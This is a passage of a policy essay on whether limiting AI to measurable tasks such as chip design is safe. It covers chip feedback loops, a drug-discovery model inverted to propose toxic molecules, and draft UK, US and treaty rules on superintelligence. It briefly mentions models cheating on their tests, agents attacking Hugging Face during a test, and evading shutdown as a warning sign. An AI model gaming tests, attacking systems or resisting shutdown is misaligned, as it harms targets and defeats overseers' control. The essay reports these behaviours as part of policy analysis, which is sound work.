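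New chips also take time to replace old ones. A company that swaps a quarter of its chips for ones twice as fast increases its total computing power by only 25 per cent. Expanding the supply beyond what existing factories can make takes even longer, because it requires building new factories and connecting them to enough electricity.

Manufacturing delays therefore give companies and governments some time to respond to the chip loop. They would give much less protection against the software loop, which could run for a year on chips already in data centres before the first chip it helped design was ready.

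None of these estimates shows that faster AI progress is harmful. Ricursive's founders and their investors want it. The case for harm is that developers would have less time to find and fix problems such as models that cheat on their tests. Someone who thinks developers can fix these problems quickly will worry less about the loop, even if they accept the same estimate of its strength.

### A drug-discovery program with its goal reversed

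Harm can also come more directly, from a person who deliberately asks for a bad result. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines, had to prepare a conference presentation on how people might misuse the technology. According to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), its researchers got a drug-discovery program to propose 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours.

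The program normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. The researchers reversed this part of the score, so the same search favoured those molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of research on cancer drugs, says that the results included known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and they withheld operational details when they published the work as a warning.

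According to the review, the experiment showed how easy it was to redirect the program, but not how toxic the new structures were. Some may be harmless. The heat predictor in the chip-placement study seemed less accurate on unfamiliar layouts. A toxicity predictor could have the same weakness, but someone intending harm would not need every suggestion to be right.

The researchers told the program to look for toxic molecules, and it did. It stayed within its domain, and its goal matched what they intended. They could redirect it with a small change because that goal was an explicit score. Making a goal measurable therefore does not prevent someone from choosing a harmful one.

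Reversing the score used to optimise a chip would be much less dangerous, since it would only produce a slow chip that wasted power. Misuse of chips usually starts later, when someone chooses what to run on them. An engineer who improves a processor cannot know whether its buyer will use it to study cancer or to break into a hospital's computers.

### Whether misuse counts against the proposal

A defender of the proposal can reply that it was meant to avoid the failures that come from optimising for subjective values, not to prevent misuse. In the drug experiment, people asked for toxic molecules on purpose. They could have caused similar trouble by hiring a chemist, and that would not show that the chemist had misunderstood human values.

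This reply is right about the proposal's aim, so the drug experiment does not refute the proposal's explanation of why AI systems go wrong. But the reply can call narrow optimisation "safe" only by using the word to mean free from one kind of mistake. A regulator who supervised drug discovery less closely because its results were measurable would still have to deal with people who wanted poisons.

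The reply also works less well for the loop between AI and chips. A company could follow the proposal exactly and still contribute to the dangers that motivated it, even if nobody had bad intentions. Ricursive's customers, for example, might only want cheaper computation, but their orders could speed up AI development in every domain, including those the proposal would close.

### Energy and medicine

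Better chips also have large benefits, which a defender can argue outweigh the risks. In the talk that Infobae covered, Goldie predicted that demand for computation would grow at least 10,000-fold within five years. She argued that the industry should meet this demand by designing more efficient chips and making better use of existing factories and data centres, instead of building 10,000 times as many data centres.

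If she is right about demand, computing with today's chips would use 10,000 times as much electricity as it does now. Chips ten times as efficient would reduce that to 1,000 times as much, a huge saving, but total consumption would still rise. Cheaper computation would probably also create some extra demand, which would use up part of the saving.

The medical benefits are easier to defend, because faster chips let researchers search through more candidate drugs. Banning AI from chip design to prevent misuse would slow that work too.

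These are good reasons to allow AI in chip design, but they are better evidence that it is worthwhile than that it is safe. Someone still has to weigh them against the risks, for example by deciding how many months of earlier access to a new drug would justify having less time to test a powerful AI model. That trade-off can't be measured. It requires a judgement about what people value, which restricting AI to chip design was meant to avoid.

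### Safeguards at the point of use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put the safeguards elsewhere. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. Electricity's effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, however quickly the underlying methods improve. They think recursive self-improvement may be possible but expect AI's role in developing AI to grow gradually.

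Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that whether an AI capability is harmful depends on context that a model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. *AI safety is not a model property* adds that this kind of misuse doesn't require getting around a model's safety training. The main defences are therefore email filters, secure browsers and staff training. A chip has even less context than a language model, so the argument applies at least as strongly to chips.

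Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, applies the same approach to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology, track dangerous materials and use AI to assess the risk of new compounds. Such defences would also help against someone with a list of toxic molecules, whether or not the list came from an AI system.

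Slow adoption protects people from sudden economic change, but attackers do not have to wait for companies to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences. They also say the American government has done too little to strengthen these defences.

The writer Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effect on jobs is slow, but he thinks its dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. He worries especially about abilities that even a model's developers do not expect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such restrictions might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones.

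The attack on Hugging Face fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, because the agents did the damage during a test, before any customer had used them for that work. Stronger security at Hugging Face, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have stopped the agents, but tighter limits on them would have protected every possible target.

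Of the three replies, this one best supports calling the proposal "safe", because it explains how people could use powerful chips without serious harm. That safety would come from screening, security and other defences outside chip design, and would last only as long as someone maintained them. The reply also weakens the case for drawing the line at measurable tasks. If harm depends mainly on use, a task's measurability indicates how easily engineers can find a mistake in the result, but is a poor guide to how much damage a correct result could do.

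## Laws and treaties that would confine AI to narrow uses

The argument's fifth premise is that a rule can separate the safe domains from the rest and still preserve enough of AI's benefit. Since 2025, several people have drafted rules that would stop the most powerful AI systems and let more limited ones continue. Legislators have introduced versions in Britain and the United States, but neither has become law. These drafts show what kind of line people choose when writing an actual rule.

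### Limits on computing power

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaChip can do only one job, placing blocks on a chip, so it would not fit that description however well it did that job.

In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. He would prohibit mainly a runaway to superintelligence. General-purpose models already exist and raise many borderline cases, so he would have strong institutions manage them. For anything prohibited, he wants definitions that are "as crisp as possible" and enforcement that is practical.

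Computing power suits these requirements because inspectors can measure it, the most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and the chips that supply it are scarce and hard to make. Manufacturers could also build controls into the chips. One control would stop a chip after a fixed amount of work until a regulator authorised more. Another would let a chip connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of any cluster.

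A draft treaty applies the same idea between countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring.
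- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A company could therefore train a placement program on them for a week without asking for permission.

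Scher and colleagues say that many near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly above the upper limit. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the treaty, nobody could train a new model on that scale, for chip design or any other purpose, but people could keep using existing ones on monitored chips.

A fixed limit on computing power also permits more capable models as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained at the limit three years from now would match one trained today with eight times the limit. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect.

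Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

### The British bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament (2026) lists it as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill.

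The UK government declined to support a bill to ban superintelligent AI but left open narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government repeated that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November and was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

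ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets out the scheme in detail. It would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence, defined as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is almost identical to the one Pinsent Masons quotes from Sobel's bill, though other clauses may have changed before he introduced it.

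The draft also covers what it calls precursors, four of which are skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving an AI system's ability in any of these skills, and manage other abilities that could carry over to these skills. Programming is a likely example, since a model that gets better at finding faults in code may also get better at exploiting them. The draft contains no exemption for narrow AI, although the precautions must be proportionate to the risk.

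Chip design appears in another part of the draft, which would ban automated AI research. ControlAI includes in this the aim of having AI systems design, verify, optimise or manufacture hardware intended mainly for AI. The ban applies only if the system acts with "material autonomy", which has two conditions:

1. The system decides or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods of the work.
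2. No person has specified or approved them in advance of each material stage.

An individual who broke this ban could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

Chip design, the field most often offered as safe for AI optimisation, is therefore one of the few that the draft singles out, presumably because better AI chips help developers build more powerful AI. Verkor's agent designed a small general-purpose processor core on its own, which the ban would not cover. If the agent designed an AI chip the same way, Verkor could be committing a serious crime, even though engineers can measure both chips equally well.

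It is less clear how the ban would apply to Google. AlphaChip materially influences the design of an AI chip, but Google's engineers could approve each layout before the next stage of the work. AlphaEvolve tests many versions of a circuit before Google's designers approve one. A court would have to decide whether that testing was itself a stage that needed approval in advance.

### The American bill

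In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Accounts differ on which systems it would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Both also include systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matched people at a wide range of office work would be illegal under the summary's wording but not under the newspaper's.

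The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the department would adjust each year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones. A chip company could still train a small placement program, but it could not adapt a covered language model to write better Verilog, even with reliable tests.

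The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs of superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement. The last might apply to some chip work. A regulator might have to decide whether an AI system that designs its successor's chips is improving itself.

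S. 2938, another Senate bill, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. The draft treaty sets a threshold 100 times lower and would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Training a model on the scale of gpt-oss-120B would be illegal under the treaty, but the model would be below the threshold in both American bills.

The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee after the November 2026 elections, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports. The Democrats won control of both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the bill, wants its main measures to be the party's first priority. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

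In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. They would need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as legal protection for AI company employees who report dangers, have a better chance of passing.

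### Where the proposals draw their lines

| Proposal | Where the line falls | What it leaves alone | Chip design by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's essay | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Specialised tools; general models under regulation | A placement program is outside the objection; a general model would need managing |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Computing power used in training, plus some research topics | Training below 10^22 FLOP; use of existing models | The training limits do not depend on the task |
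| ControlAI's UK draft | Threat to state security, precursor skills and autonomy | No named exemption for narrow AI | A crime for AI chips if the system has material autonomy |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Capability for the permanent ban, computing power for the pause | Smaller systems without dangerous traits | A small program is allowed; no new training or fine-tuning of covered models during the pause |

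ControlAI has shared a separate draft with members of the US Congress. Its founder, Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that the draft would ban superintelligence but let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue.

None of these proposals uses measurable value as its test. ControlAI's UK draft comes closest in wording, because it requires a restricted resource to be "measurable by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput". But this refers to inputs to an AI system, such as computing power, not to whether the system's performance on a task can be measured.

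A law that allowed AI optimisation wherever people could measure success would let developers train for much of what these proposals are trying to prevent, because several of the skills that worry ControlAI are easy to score. A program can check whether an attacker has reached a protected file, and a bank balance shows how much money a system has acquired. Even political persuasion can eventually be measured by counting votes.

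### Three applications of a measurability test

A law limiting AI optimisation to measurable tasks might read: "A person may optimise an AI system for a task only if independent testers, given the same result, would assign it nearly the same score."

A block-placement program would easily pass a legal test of measurability, because testers can calculate a layout's wirelength and get the same answer, as TILOS did with AlphaChip's cost functions. Block-level wirelength would pass too, although the placement studies found that it poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Allowing the program is the right decision, but measurability is a poor reason for it. The program is safe mainly because it can only output positions and engineers check its work later, and a lawyer applying the test would not have to consider either fact.

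A general-purpose model licensed only for chip work would meet a requirement for measurable results in most of its tasks, since engineers can test its code and measure its circuits. That requirement does not address the main risk, which is that the model can still act outside its licensed task. Even legitimate chip work, such as testing a processor for the Spectre vulnerability, may require it to write attack code.

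A measurability test would forbid the model from writing a chip's specification, because testers may disagree about what the chip should do. The test would block fairly harmless work, in which the model proposes requirements and a person chooses among them, but allow the model to run programs unsupervised. A regulator could attach conditions to the licence, such as no internet access and a separate computer for the final checks. These would improve safety much more than requiring the task to be measurable.

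A loan-approval system scored on repayments would also pass, because two accountants reading the same records would agree on which borrowers repaid on time. But the score leaves out most of what applicants care about.

Suppose a lender gains £100 when a borrower repays a loan and loses £600 when one defaults. If p is the chance of repayment, the lender expects a profit when

100p > 600(1 − p)

which means p must be above about 86 per cent. Now suppose that a program can predict repayment only from where applicants live. In one district 88 per cent of applicants would repay, and in another 84 per cent would. The program approves everyone in the first district and refuses everyone in the second. If 1,000 people apply from the second district, it turns down 840 who would have repaid.

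The 88 per cent repayment rate in the lender's records is accurate but provides no information about those 840 people. If most of them belong to the same ethnic group, the program may also be discriminating against that group. The lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid without making the loan, whereas engineers can finish and measure a layout that the search rejected. The score also counts a borrower who skipped meals to repay as a complete success.

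The test therefore gives all three applications the same answer. The other proposals separate the first two, though they mostly let the third through:

| Application | Measurability test | Draft treaty | ControlAI's UK draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-placement program | Allowed | Allowed if small | Allowed if people approve each stage | Allowed if small |
| General-purpose model for chip work | Mostly allowed | Existing model allowed on monitored chips; no new one above 10^24 FLOP | A crime if it designs AI chips with material autonomy | No fine-tuning during the pause if trained with 10^25 operations or more |
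| Loan-approval system | Allowed | Allowed if small | Probably allowed | Allowed if small |

"Probably" is needed in the UK column because the draft's restricted skills include the ability to "direct" credit without meaningful human control. Read literally, that could describe an automated lender, which ControlAI surely didn't intend.

These proposals are meant to prevent loss of control, so they largely leave out unfair lending. The European Union's AI Act covers lending by listing fields of use. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk because of how their decisions affect people, regardless of how precisely a bank can measure repayments.

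A defender of the measurability test could add two conditions. People affected by the result would have to agree on what counts as better, and the system would have to be unable to reach its own scorer or anything else outside the task. The loan system would fail the first condition, and a general-purpose model with broad permissions would fail the second. This version is much better, but no instrument can establish whether people agree, so a regulator would have to make the kind of judgement that the test was supposed to avoid. The second condition concerns the system and its permissions, and it would be worth imposing whether or not anyone could measure the result.

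Enforcement would also be hard. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and, according to Scher and colleagues, could begin by checking whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. To apply a measurability test, they would also have to find out which score the developer was optimising and how it planned to use the model afterwards. A company could pass the test by training a model on circuit code and later use that model for something else.

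### Vague definitions

Limits on computing power are much clearer, but computing power is only a proxy for danger. Developers could look for ways to stay under the limit by getting more ability from the same number of operations, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set their limit low, which also restricts models that may be harmless.

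Definitions based on capability are closer to what legislators fear, but they are harder to apply. An AI system may be better than people at mathematics and worse at managing a warehouse. Someone would have to decide how many fields amount to "most", and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert. Under ControlAI's definition, a developer would have to know whether a system could defeat the police or the army, which nobody can safely test in full. The precursor rules are meant to stop development before that point, but they depend on whether a qualified person would see a "meaningful increase" in a dangerous skill, and experts could disagree about that.

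Such a law is still possible. Courts already interpret words such as "reasonable", and ControlAI's draft would let ministers specify thresholds and evaluation methods in regulations. But the vagueness would leave companies unsure what was legal, especially under the British proposal, where a mistake about autonomy could lead to a life sentence.

### Competition with China

The Standard reports that the Trump administration favours faster American development and has ruled out mandatory licensing for new models. Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill warn that slowing development would make the United States less competitive. A rival country could also use unrestricted AI against one that had given it up.

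Supporters of a halt partly accept this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without making others comply, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want a worldwide agreement with inspections. Miotti likewise wants any American ban to come with efforts to prevent the development of superintelligence everywhere. The British bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, but would not make the domestic ban conditional on it.

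The competition argument is strongest against a law that restricts only one country, and weaker against a treaty that both sides can verify. However, nobody has shown that the United States and China would accept the necessary inspections. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

### How much benefit a restriction would give up

Supporters of these proposals argue that countries can ban superintelligence and keep most of AI's benefits. Sobel told Parliament that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", and contrasted it with a superintelligence that people could not use as a tool. In remarks carried by California Insider, Miotti told *The Epoch Times* that a ban could leave "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched.

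Specialised systems such as AlphaFold and EGGPlacer give some support to the argument that a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice few benefits. The argument holds if most future benefits in medicine and engineering come from systems like these. It is weaker for work that currently needs a general-purpose model, such as turning a written specification into a working processor. Nobody has measured what share of the benefits comes from each kind of system.

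Scher and colleagues expect that a halt would sacrifice beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They also think it might last for decades. Benefits delayed that long would come too late for a patient who needs a treatment within five years.

They consider the loss of benefits justified because they think extinction is a serious possibility, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance would be unacceptable. Evan Hubinger, who proposed STEM AI and now works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, Mondaq reports. Someone who agrees about the benefits but thinks the risk is one in a million could reach the opposite conclusion.

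Whether a ban would preserve most of AI's benefits also depends on how much it covers. All of these proposals would leave some general-purpose AI in use. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, and Aguirre would regulate such models instead of prohibiting them. A rule that limited AI to tasks with measurable success would go much further. It would prohibit using a chatbot to draft a letter, explain a diagnosis or suggest a lesson plan, because independent testers would often disagree about which answer was best.
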